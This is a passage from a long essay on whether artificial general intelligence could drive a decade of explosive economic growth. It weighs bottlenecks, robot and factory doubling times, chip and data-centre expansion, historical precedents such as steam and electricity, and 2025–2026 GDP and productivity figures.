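2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI produces.
3. Someone buys the output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
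4. Cyberattacks using AI don't destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

They expect several of these to fail, so they doubt that growth will pass 10% in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5% as a more reasonable baseline, but stress that the uncertainty is enormous and that this isn't a forecast.

The list is too strict in one respect, because a burst of double-digit growth depends much more on the first three assumptions than on the fifth. In the economy of equal tasks, growth reached 15% a year without any research. Anthropic's extreme scenario also reached 15% with almost no contribution from new ideas.

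### How quickly could automation spread?

The fourfold gain from automating half the tasks gives growth of 15% a year if it takes ten years, but only 4.7% a year if it takes thirty, which is within Moll and Imas's baseline. The same technology can therefore produce either forecast, depending on how fast it spreads.

Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow growth. Most jobs include physical work, and many involve knowledge that nobody has turned into data, so even an AI with a good robot body might have to learn them at the pace of a human apprentice. He doesn't think any one of these problems would prevent explosive growth, but each would affect some sectors, and solving one problem often creates another. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after a 2005 race for driverless vehicles organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's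 research agency.

Besiroglu replies that earlier machines each replaced a small piece of production, and firms had to reorganise around them at great expense. An AI that could do whatever a person does would take over many tasks at once and fit into the way firms already work. Removing the remaining bottlenecks would also become very valuable, so investors would concentrate on doing that. Once the last ones were removed, all the gains they had held back would come at once.

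Clancy answers that removing bottlenecks has always been profitable. Americans spend far more on research than they did a century ago, but growth has not risen. According to The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, trend growth in income per head in the world's leading economy has never exceeded 3% a year. This history is good evidence against expecting a boom from another useful machine, but weaker evidence about AGI, because no earlier technology could do most jobs.

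But Besiroglu's own estimate of the timing doesn't support a ten-year transformation. He expected computing power to grow from enough to automate 20% of tasks to enough to automate 90% within a few decades. In the example above, that much automation multiplies output 64-fold, which is growth of about 15% a year if it takes thirty years. That is far above Moll and Imas's baseline, but only half the usual threshold for explosive growth.

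### What would people still pay people for?

The second assumption could fail because some jobs are messy, customers prefer people, or materials are scarce. In *Take the messy job*, Owens (2026) reports on a new book by three economists who argue that the messiest jobs, rather than the hardest, will survive AI longest. For example, in 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them and they earn more. Radiologists do many things besides reading scans, and when a machine does one part of the job well, the other parts can become more valuable.

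If AGI is on its way, messy work, with its unclear instructions and interruptions, can only delay growth. A system that can't cope with these can't do all the cognitive work people do, so it isn't AGI. People who think this problem will last for decades are disagreeing about when AGI will arrive.

Better AI doesn't remove the preference for having people do certain work. Audiences still go to live concerts even though they could listen to the best performances ever recorded. Many students prefer a classroom, and voters may insist on human judges and politicians. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep for several decades include running a kindergarten class and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night.

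These jobs could limit growth permanently, but the limit may be very high. If a tenth of all tasks needed people forever, output could still rise up to 100-fold in the example, or 27-fold with Jones and Tonetti's elasticity. Besiroglu argues that sceptics need to find many more such tasks, perhaps a quarter of the economy or more. Even then, he thinks automation could raise output 10- to 100-fold. The lower end is reasonable, since output in the example could rise up to 16-fold if a quarter of tasks needed people. A 100-fold rise would need an elasticity of about 0.7, the top of the range that Jones and Tonetti cite for capital and labour.

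Besiroglu proposes that a scarce material could hold back growth only if it is vital to the economy, has no substitute even with much better technology, and cannot be supplied in ten times the current quantity. He thinks few materials would pass all three tests, and he considers arguments about rare earths weak until someone shows that rare earths do. Land is a better candidate. It earns only a small share of income today, but Baumol's effect applies to land as well as to labour, so its share could grow as everything else became cheap. Robots, chips and electricity are scarce now, but the economy can produce more of them, so they affect how fast it grows more than how large it can get.

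### Who buys the output?

If machines did all the work and wages collapsed, it isn't clear who would buy what the machines made. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that production only makes sense if somebody eventually consumes the output. Even the very rich have only 24 hours a day to enjoy what they buy. If owners spent all their income on building more machines, the result would resemble China's ghost cities, full of buildings nobody wants.

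This doesn't make growth impossible. Any earnings that a firm's workers don't receive go to its owners, who can spend or invest them, and GDP includes both. The Foundation for American Innovation also accepts that a general shortage of demand is a short-run problem that governments and central banks can correct. A badly managed transition could still cause a deep recession, in which case the economy would lose several years of growth.

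The second half of the assumption, that firms invest enough, is harder to satisfy. Korinek and Suh's 18% growth requires an economy to invest 56% of its output, and people may not want to save that much. If they preferred to spend their new wealth, growth could stay moderate for as long as machines remained expensive. A large enough fall in machine prices would remove this limit, because the same amount of saving would buy many more machines.

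### Weak links make attacks more damaging

Jones argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but could make its harms arrive sooner. An attacker can damage the whole chain by breaking one link, for instance by using an AI that excels at programming to hack the financial system.

In the economy of equal tasks, disrupting some tasks can lower output much more than automating them would raise it. If a tenth of the tasks became free and unlimited, output would rise by 11% with workers staying in their current tasks. If an attack instead cut the output of those tasks to a tenth of its normal level, total output would fall by 47%. A month-long outage that severe would cost about 4% of a year's GDP, or two years' worth of normal growth. Real companies keep stocks and backups, which would reduce the loss. Attacks would have to be frequent to keep growth low by themselves, but a few bad ones could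 make banks and hospitals much slower to let AI into their systems.

### Does research need time?

Clancy points out that much of research is waiting. Diseases take time to progress, and engineers have to build a rocket before they can see it fail. Besiroglu replies that if AI put a thousand times as much thought into research, engineers could launch tens or hundreds of rocket designs at nearly the same time instead of one a year. They could also design experiments that reveal more, and replace some with simulations. Clancy finds each of these ideas possible but speculative, and notes that the case for explosive growth needs many of them to work.

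The Foundation for American Innovation doubts that returns to research would hold up, even if research involved no waiting. Erdil and Besiroglu use a figure of 0.32 doublings of productivity per doubling of research effort. The foundation expects that figure to fall towards zero as AI researchers multiply, unless there is a major breakthrough. It also cites the economist Thomas Philippon, who finds that productivity tends to rise by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage. In the past 130 years of American data, that amount changed only once, around 1930, after electricity had spread. If AI had the same kind of effect, the yearly amount would increase, so percentage growth would jump and then slowly decline.

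One change in 130 years is very little to base a rule on. The pattern also comes from a period when people did the research and their number grew slowly, so it can't show what would happen with millions of new AI researchers a year.

### Regulation and deliberate slowing

Laws already protect a lot of work from automation. Doctors, lawyers, plumbers and cosmetologists need licences, new drugs need clinical trials, and new buildings need planning permission. Clancy expects governments to adapt these rules to AI eventually, at the speed of ordinary democratic politics.

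Besiroglu thinks regulation might keep growth near its historical rate, but he isn't confident that it would. In 2023 the cost of training a given AI system was falling by about 60% a year. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost about $10,000 ten years later, and effective restrictions would then require surveillance on a possibly unprecedented scale. He also expects the profits from AI to create enormous pressure to change the rules, and fears that the owners of AI could gain political power as human labour lost its value.

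Falling training costs are a strong argument against trying to keep AI out of people's hands, but a weaker one against rules about its use, because a pharmacy can refuse an AI's prescription however little the AI cost to train. Besiroglu concedes that regulation has arguably held back nuclear power and human genetic modification. Clancy notes that the political argument assumes AI has already become powerful enough to transform the economy, which is the point in dispute.

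Governments might also slow AI down because they consider it dangerous. Jones shows how much growth it could be worth giving up to reduce that danger. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over two decades, that comes to about 5% of GDP a year. He uses the calculation to argue for far more spending on safety, possibly funded by a tax on AI chips, rather than a halt. But a voter who believed AI posed a 1% risk of death could reasonably choose slower growth.

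Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine arguments against explosive growth, including regulation, production bottlenecks, the difficulty of making AI do what people intend, and the pace of automation. They conclude that none decisively rules it out. That is a fair answer to the claim that explosive growth is impossible, but it doesn't show that growth will be explosive, because several obstacles that are each surmountable could together cause a long delay.

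### Would GDP register the gains?

Moll and Imas add that GDP may miss part of what AI does for people. A speaker on Epoch AI's podcast *Epoch After Hours* says that "real GDP is not a quantity." Statisticians can't add phones to haircuts, so they average the growth of each product, weighted by spending. This works badly for new products. Nobody could buy antibiotics in 1900, for example, so there is no earlier quantity to compare with today's.

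Health could be the largest omission from GDP. Conversable Economist suggests that AI-based research might give people alive today several more decades of healthy life. GDP would include what they spent on treatment, but not the value of the extra years.

Weak links would limit real growth as well as measured growth. In Jones and Tonetti's calculation, free software adds less than 1% to GDP, and this reflects a small real gain, because people with all the software they could want still need houses and nurses. GDP also missed many of the benefits of electricity and antibiotics, so the old 2% trend understates past growth too. Mismeasurement could explain away slow growth after AGI only if GDP missed a much larger share of the benefits than it did in the past.

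### A lower ceiling or a longer wait?

Of these obstacles, only a lasting preference for work done by people and a truly fixed resource such as land can permanently limit the size of the economy. Neither prevents a decade of very fast growth before the economy reaches that limit, unless it affects a large part of the economy from the start. The others only delay growth, because robots will improve, laws can change, and people can learn new jobs.

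Whether weak links can keep growth slow over a single decade depends on how fast automation happens. In the economy of equal tasks, growth from automation stays below 10% a year only if the fourfold gain from automating half the tasks takes at least 15 years and the hundredfold gain from automating 90% takes at least 48. With an elasticity of 0.3, the minimums are about 10 and 35 years. Moll and Imas's forecast is therefore fairly safe if AI takes over less than half of all work by 2040. If AI takes over most work by then, weak links alone are unlikely to keep growth in single digits, and one of the other obstacles would have to slow it.

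Clancy gave a 10 to 20% chance of explosive growth once AI can do most human tasks, and Besiroglu gave 65%. By the end of their debate, Besiroglu considered anything from 25 to 75% reasonable. Both used the debate's definition, which requires a full decade of such growth, and neither predicted it for the 2020s. Besiroglu expected most of the automation to happen around the middle of the century.

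## How fast could factories, robots and power supply expand?

A company can copy a trained AI system in minutes, but somebody has to build every robot, factory and power station. If AI can do most work within a few years, growth will also depend on how quickly the world can produce machines to do the physical work.

### Robots that build robots

In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note from the think tank Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) argue that physical production could speed up its own growth, much as AI research might. They expect this to start later and go more slowly than in AI research, because physical work is more varied, data about it is expensive to collect, and factories take longer to build than AI systems take to train. They describe three stages.

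In the first stage, people still do the manual work, but AI directs them. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so AI could advise them continuously, and AI would plan whole factories and building projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that output could double if average workers performed like the best ones, triple if every firm ran as well as the top firms, and double again if office workers moved into manual jobs. Together these would raise output twelvefold, which they round to ten. This gain would come only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently a person can work.

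A tenfold rise in output is probably too high an estimate unless the number of machines also grows. In the standard production function, with an exponent of 0.6 on labour, four times as much effective labour raises output only 2.3-fold if capital stays the same. Multiplying this by the threefold gain from better management gives a rise of about sevenfold. Even if physical output only tripled over ten years, it would grow 12% a year without any new robots.

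In the second stage, robots replace the workers. A whole set of factories could then make everything needed for a second set, though no single robot would copy itself. Growth would depend on how long it took to make the second set. The third stage is nanotechnology, machines that build things on an atomic scale. Davidson and Hadshar use biology as a guide to the maximum speed. In good conditions, fruit fly populations double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. This stage is very speculative, and a forecast for the first ten years depends much more on the second stage.

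### How long would the machines take to double?

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time from American manufacturing, which produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all of that output had been new buildings and equipment, manufacturing could have reproduced its own capital in about two years. They think better management by AI would shorten this to a year or less.

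The other estimate starts with how long one robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, with the skill of a very good worker, might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. The estimate rises to about a year because companies would eventually have to build new factories instead of using existing ones, and building in a hurry is expensive. An appendix ends with a looser estimate of "a few years".

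Robots also wear out. If each one lasts five years, about a fifth need replacing every year. As in Trammell and Korinek's model, the growth rate is the share of output reinvested, times a robot's yearly output per dollar of its cost, minus depreciation. If owners reinvest everything as they earn it, the growth rate is 2.4 − 0.2 = 2.2 a year, and the number of robots doubles in just under four months (ln 2 ÷ 2.2 years). The table also shows what happens if each robot needs expensive factories and tools, or if owners reinvest less.

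| Cost of a robot and its share of the factories | All output reinvested | Half reinvested | A quarter reinvested |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 4 months | 8 months | 21 months |
| $200,000 | 8 months | 21 months | 7 years |
| $400,000 | 21 months | 7 years | The number of robots shrinks |

A robot's lifetime hardly matters when robots are cheap and owners reinvest everything, but it matters a lot at the other extreme. In the last cell of the table, the number of robots would double every 14 years if each lasted ten years, instead of shrinking toward zero. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that earnings from robots would not have to fund the expansion at first, because such high returns would attract outside investors.

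The $240,000 is the weakest figure in this example because it is what buyers pay for manual work while that work is scarce. The price would fall as robots multiplied. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) relies less on wages by using input-output tables, the US government's record of what each industry buys from every other. For example, making steel takes ore and electricity, making machinery takes steel, and building a steelworks takes both machinery and concrete. A method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann combines these tables with data on how much equipment each industry has and how fast it wears out to calculate the fastest rate at which the whole system can reproduce itself.

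Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* adds the costs and delays one at a time. It assumes that factories run around the clock, with normal stops for maintenance, and that technology never improves.

| Assumption added | Growth rate a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computers cost money | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Mining and energy need more equipment | 0.70 | 12 months |
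| New equipment and buildings take time | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

In the series, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computers lengthens the doubling time from 11 to 18 months, though Binder writes that even a rise this large would make no significant difference.

These results are close to Davidson and Hadshar's, but the agreement isn't independent confirmation. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder with helping to suggest their first method, and both analyses use American data and assume that machines can already do all the work.

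### Starting from today's economy

A doubling time of about a year applies to an economy that already consists mostly of heavy industry. Machinery makes up 1.1% of American output today, compared with 17% in Binder's fastest-growing economy. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the transition from today's economy to that one without letting anyone's consumption fall. Binder measures progress by energy output, because everything needs energy and its supply expands slowly.

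If the economy reinvests half its output and new capital takes six months to come into use, energy output doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again 2.3 years later. If later doublings also take 2.3 years, energy output after ten years would be about 11 times today's, an average growth rate of 27% a year. If the economy reinvests 30% and the delay is one year, energy output takes 6.7 years to double and more than ten years to quadruple, so growth over the decade averages less than 15% a year.

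Even the slower case would be much faster than the Industrial Revolution. But both cases start from the point when machines can do all physical work, which may be years after AGI. Binder also doesn't convert physical output into GDP, because the prices of machine-made goods would collapse. If people spent only a fifth of their money on such goods, 27% growth in the output of those goods would add about five percentage points to GDP growth.

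Better technology would make all this faster. Davidson and Hadshar expect the cost of making a robot to halve after the number of robots has doubled between one and five times, and halving the cost would double the growth rate. If each halving takes three doublings and the first three doublings take a year each, the next three would take six months each and the three after that three months each. There would then be 512 times as many robots after five and a quarter years. The range of one to five doublings comes from cost trends in other industries, and in some of those it took ten doublings to halve the cost.

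### How fast has production grown before?

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) collects cases in which sudden demand forced producers to expand quickly. The table converts the growth rates in these cases into doubling times. It also includes Davidson and Hadshar's figure for recent consumer and energy products, and China, the largest case of East Asian catch-up growth. China's economy grew by roughly 10% a year for about three decades.

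| What grew | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 5 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 6 months |
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 8 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 13 months |
| US and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 16 months |
| Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars | About 2 years |
| China's economy, about 1980 to 2010 | About 7 years |

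Producers have repeatedly doubled their output of a single product in less than a year, but China's whole economy took about seven times as long to double. Part of the reason is that wartime governments converted car factories to make military vehicles, and a country can't expand every industry at the expense of the others. Even with wartime urgency and huge government funding, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

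These cases are a good guide to the first few years of a robot boom, when people would still build the factories and could take resources from other industries. They are a much weaker guide to later years, because production in all of them needed human workers, and Binder's argument is about what happens when it no longer does.

### Robots in late 2026

The International Federation of Robotics reports that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before. There are now 5 million in use, up 9%, and at that rate the number doubles every eight years. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output was doubling every six months, but most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing.

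*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) calculates that the number of humanoids would have to grow by 73.5% a year for 25 years to match the human population by 2050. That means doubling about every 15 months, close to Binder's rate for a fully automated economy. The number of humanoids is growing faster than that today, but because people are building them, this growth isn't evidence that robots can reproduce themselves.

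Robots are becoming more capable. Binder notes that language models can now run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs. Developers also train AI on recordings of people operating machines by remote control, and robots using this AI can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. But in April 2026 Denain and Rivière still judged that most humanoid robots couldn't do much useful work.

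Binder argues that the remaining problem is mostly control. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, so machines can do skilled work when something intelligent operates them. An AI that could do every remote job, including mechanical engineering and animation, should be able to operate a robot too.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) is much less optimistic. The paradox is that handling objects is easy for people but very hard for computers. In the paper's numerical example, machines take over cognitive work after about 11 years and physical work after 92. The gap depends on assumptions about how much computation each kind of work needs and how fast computing power grows. If computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, roughly the current rate for AI chips, work that needed a thousand times as much computation would follow only seven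 and a half years later, though that delay could still make a one-decade forecast wrong.

Once the robots worked well, manufacturers would need time to build them. Denain and Rivière imagine that demand suddenly becomes almost unlimited at the end of 2027, with people still running the factories. They think producers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Current output is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Factories are less of a problem, because making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas and at most 120,000 people to run them.

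Ten million robots that each did the work of six people would replace 60 million workers, a small fraction of the billions who do physical work, so robots could hardly cause explosive growth by 2030. If production then doubled every year, the robots made from 2030 to 2035 could do the work of 3.8 billion people. Even with an early breakthrough, most of the effect would come in the second half of the decade.

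### Chips, data centres and electricity

AI computing is already expanding about as fast as a wartime industry. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI.

Some of this growth comes from better chips. Davidson and Hadshar note that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years, which is a 1.4-fold gain each year. The rest has to come from spending, which would need to grow about 1.8-fold a year. AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, and at that rate it would pass $5 trillion in three years. Epoch AI thinks that speeding up chip production further would require dramatic economic changes. The big cloud companies also have less and less spare cash to pay for expansion. In June, Epoch AI's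 *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

The largest AI data centre is now Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, with about 1,037 megawatts of power for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The next largest, Colossus 2, has about 946 megawatts. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. If it is the largest site then, the record capacity will have taken about 16 months to double.

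Epoch AI (2025) found that developers can build a gigawatt data center in two years or less. They also need permits and a grid that can supply the power. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) describes growing problems with power, supply chains, local opposition and new legislation. Developers still proposed 84 new sites of more than 100 megawatts each in the first half of 2026. Together these would need at least 8.4 gigawatts, and proposing them is much easier than building the power stations to supply them.

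### Mines, building sites and experiments

Mineral shortages are the least convincing reason to expect slow growth. Mining is only about 1% of output, and Binder calculates that realistic increases in the cost of extracting metals would lower the growth rate from 0.79 to about 0.77.

Energy is a bigger problem. Building enough capital to quadruple the economy would use up most of the remaining oil, and burning coal instead would severely damage the climate. Switching entirely to nuclear or solar power would lengthen the doubling time from 11 months to about a year and a half. The solar figure assumes four hours of battery storage. Binder agreed this was not enough when a reader raised the issue in the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

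Another commenter suggested that advanced chips could be the main bottleneck, because chipmaking is very complex and new plants take a long time to build. Binder doubted this, since chips account for a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, but had not studied it in detail. However, a small share of the cost doesn't show that producers can expand quickly. For example, reducers are also a small part of a robot, but there are only enough of them for half a million humanoids a year.

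Long construction times slow growth but don't stop it. If buildings took about four years to construct, so that builders committed materials an average of two years before the buildings became useful, the economy would still double in 17 months.

Slow experiments matter mainly before the boom starts. Binder's calculation needs no new research once machines can do all the work, but it assumes that the research to create those machines is finished. Robots have to learn partly from real objects, and engineers have to run a robot's joints to find out how long they last. If this work took ten years, it would delay the fast growth by that long.

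The best general reply to these objections is that AGI would provide an enormous amount of cheap expert labour. Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock, with AI organising deliveries, could build a factory in three to six months. There is some evidence that delays can shrink this much. According to Denain and Rivière, companies with enough money can build a factory in China in six to nine months. Similar projects elsewhere usually take two years or more, and the physics of steel and concrete can't explain the difference.

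But a million AI engineers can't make a planning authority approve a power line or a town accept a data centre. Binder expects regulation to slow the build-out until competition overcomes it, because investors would move to whichever state or country allowed them to build. If an automated economy doubled every year, a country that waited two years longer than an equally large rival would find the rival producing four times as much.

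## How quickly is AI changing the economy so far?

Robots have barely begun to change what the economy produces, but AI software has had more time to have an effect. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and more than a billion people now use AI. The history of earlier inventions suggests that official statistics might not show any sign of change yet, even if AI is going to transform the economy within about ten years.

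### Steam, electricity and computers

Economists call a technology that spreads to most of the economy, such as steam, electricity or computing, a "general-purpose technology". James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) estimates that steam added almost nothing to British productivity growth before 1830. That year, steam engines supplied only as much power as water wheels and made up about 1.5% of the country's capital.

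Crafts adds together two effects. Extra engines raise output in proportion to the share of national income that engines earn, and cheaper steam power frees resources for other uses. From 1850 to 1870, steam horsepower per worker grew by 5.2% a year. But engines earned only 1.2% of national income, so the extra engines raised productivity growth by 0.06 percentage points a year (5.2 × 0.012). Cheaper power added another 0.06 points, and railways added 0.26. The table compares steam with computers, using American figures that Crafts takes from the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel.

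| Technology | Period | Points added to yearly growth in output per worker or hour |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| | 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| | 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Computers and telecoms, US | 1974–1990 | 0.68 |
| | 1991–1995 | 0.87 |
| | 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

Steam spread slowly because it was expensive. One horsepower cost a Lancashire textile mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, but £8 by 1870. High-pressure engines burned less than half as much coal as Watt's, but they weren't economical in textile mills until better boilers arrived in the 1840s.

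With electricity, the main delay was in reorganising factories. Around 1900, two decades after the light bulb, only 3% of homes had electric light and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, according to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. *Computer and Dynamo*, by the economic historian Paul David, used this history to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. In a steam-powered factory, one engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. Many owners who switched to electricity just replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor, because managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work. That often required a new building, and few owners would demolish a factory that was still profitable.

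The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Crafts thinks the real puzzle is why people expected so much so soon. Computers were already adding more to growth than steam ever had, even after allowing for price statistics that slightly overstate their contribution.

The delay has become shorter each time. By Crafts's count, it was about 80 years for steam and 40 for electricity, and it was perhaps 25 for computers, counting from the first microprocessor in 1971. Three cases are too few to predict the next delay, especially as each delay depends on which invention it is counted from. They are more useful for judging the size of the effect. If AI added 1.8 percentage points to American growth, as computers did in their best years, growth would rise from about 2% to about 4%. Even the mildest version of an industrial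 revolution in a decade needs more than 6%. So AI would have to raise growth much more than earlier general-purpose technologies did, as well as spread faster.

### The productivity J-curve

Statistics can also understate productivity in the early years of a new technology. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Firms have to retrain staff and redesign their work before they benefit from the technology. This is an investment, but national accounts leave out most of it, so the firms seem to be using more labour to produce the same amount.

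Suppose a firm with 100 workers makes $10 million worth of goods a year. It takes five workers off production for a year to reorganise the business, and output falls to $9.5 million. The next year the five return to production and each of the 100 workers produces 10% more, so output is $11 million. Measured productivity falls by 5%, then rises by 16%, although the real improvement is 10%.

Because of the J-curve, a weak year for productivity doesn't prove that AI doesn't work, but the effect can't conceal a boom for long. If every firm spent a constant 2% of its working time on reorganisation, measured productivity would always be about 2% too low, but its growth rate would be correct. To lower measured growth by one percentage point every year, the share of all working time spent on this uncounted work would have to rise by one percentage point each year.

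### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor think AI will follow a similar path. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, class it with electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to unfold over decades. In Narayanan's World Bank talk, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, he sets out four stages between an invention and its effect on the economy:

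| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Trials of how much it helps people | Getting from capable to reliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | Learning, safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation of products | Economic statistics | Reorganising firms, changing laws and norms |

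In a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say they would expect slow change even if AI improved very quickly, because the main obstacles lie outside the technology. Air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-twentieth-century equipment despite the obvious drawbacks. They also find that AI rarely speeds up the bottleneck in a process, because earlier software has already captured many of the available gains. In law, both sides can use AI to produce more arguments without anyone being better off.

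A company can deploy a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but what matters is diffusion, meaning how many of them use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after reasoning models appeared in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users tried one on a given day. ChatGPT gained its first 100 million users in about two months, but apparently took roughly another year to reach 200 million. In an American Medical Association survey, the share of doctors asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% to 12% in 2024.

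These examples date from 2025 or earlier, and the one about reasoning models also supports the opposite conclusion. Use of these models rose sharply when OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose automatically when to reason at length. This product change removed much of the obstacle almost at once, so law or habit was not what had kept most people from using them.

### Why AI could spread faster

AI runs on phones and computers that people already own, so workplaces don't need new buildings to use it, and a company can improve it for all its users at once. It is also getting cheaper much faster than steam did. The cost of steam power fell by about 60% between 1830 and 1870. If the computation a dollar buys doubles every two years, the cost of computation falls that far in less than three years, even without better software.

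AI can also help install itself. A coding agent can connect a firm's old databases, translate its programs into a modern language and write the instructions for staff. Steam engines could not help redesign the factories that used them. But this work still takes people. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and to farmers, to adapt AI to their needs.

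These advantages shorten the first three stages more than the last. AI could draft a new drug-prescribing rule in a minute, but a regulator would still have to approve it, and a hospital would have to decide who is responsible for mistakes.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, objects that a slow start doesn't make AI similar to past technologies, since its effects could be gradual at first and sudden later. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. In 2025 they thought researchers were nowhere near that point. That judgement looks more doubtful now that METR has found that AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic, but Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about hospitals and regulators doesn't depend on it.

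### Growth from building AI

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, credits AI construction, software investment and consumer spending for the upward revision of the third-quarter figure from 3.4%.

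An annual rate shows how much the economy would grow if it kept up one quarter's pace for a year. Growth was only 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025 and 2.1% in the first quarter of 2026. Over the year to September 2026, the economy grew by about 2.2%, close to its usual rate.

Investment in AI is growing far faster than the economy. Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, reported that the first estimate for the quarter showed spending rising at an annual rate of 37.4% on information-processing equipment and 9.6% on software. But GDP counts only what a country produces. If an American company buys a $1 million server from Taiwan, investment rises by $1 million, imports rise by the same amount, and American GDP doesn't change.

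In *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen measure AI spending's contribution to growth by adding up investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtracting net imports of computer equipment. AI spending added about 0.73 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2026, a third of the total, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). That figure is what remains after subtracting 0.45 points for net imports of computers and parts.

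In the third quarter, imports seem to have cancelled out the direct boost from equipment. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips took away. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) reports an estimate by analysts at the Russian company Euler that imports of AI equipment subtracted about 1.5 percentage points from US GDP growth. Buyers were hurrying to import equipment before a 15% tariff on products made from polysilicon took effect on 4 December. Neither comparison is complete. Econbrowser's, for example, leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which is mostly domestic.

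Estimates of AI's contribution to US growth in 2025 differ widely, partly because they treat imports differently. Gizmodo's *AI Added Basically Zero to US Economic Growth Last Year* contrasts Goldman Sachs's estimate of basically zero with a calculation by the Harvard economist Jason Furman. He found that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of growth in the first half of the year. His figure includes investment in ordinary office computers and does not subtract imports.

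None of these figures measures what AI does after companies buy it. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ever uses the computers inside. A transformation would have to appear in what the rest of the economy produces.

### Growth from using AI

Output per hour worked is a better indicator. In American businesses outside farming, it rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The bureau had first estimated 3.6%. Over the full year, output per hour rose 2.4%.

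Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. This only returns growth to about its average since 1947, which is 2.2%. The period since late 2019 also includes the pandemic and the three years before ChatGPT was released.

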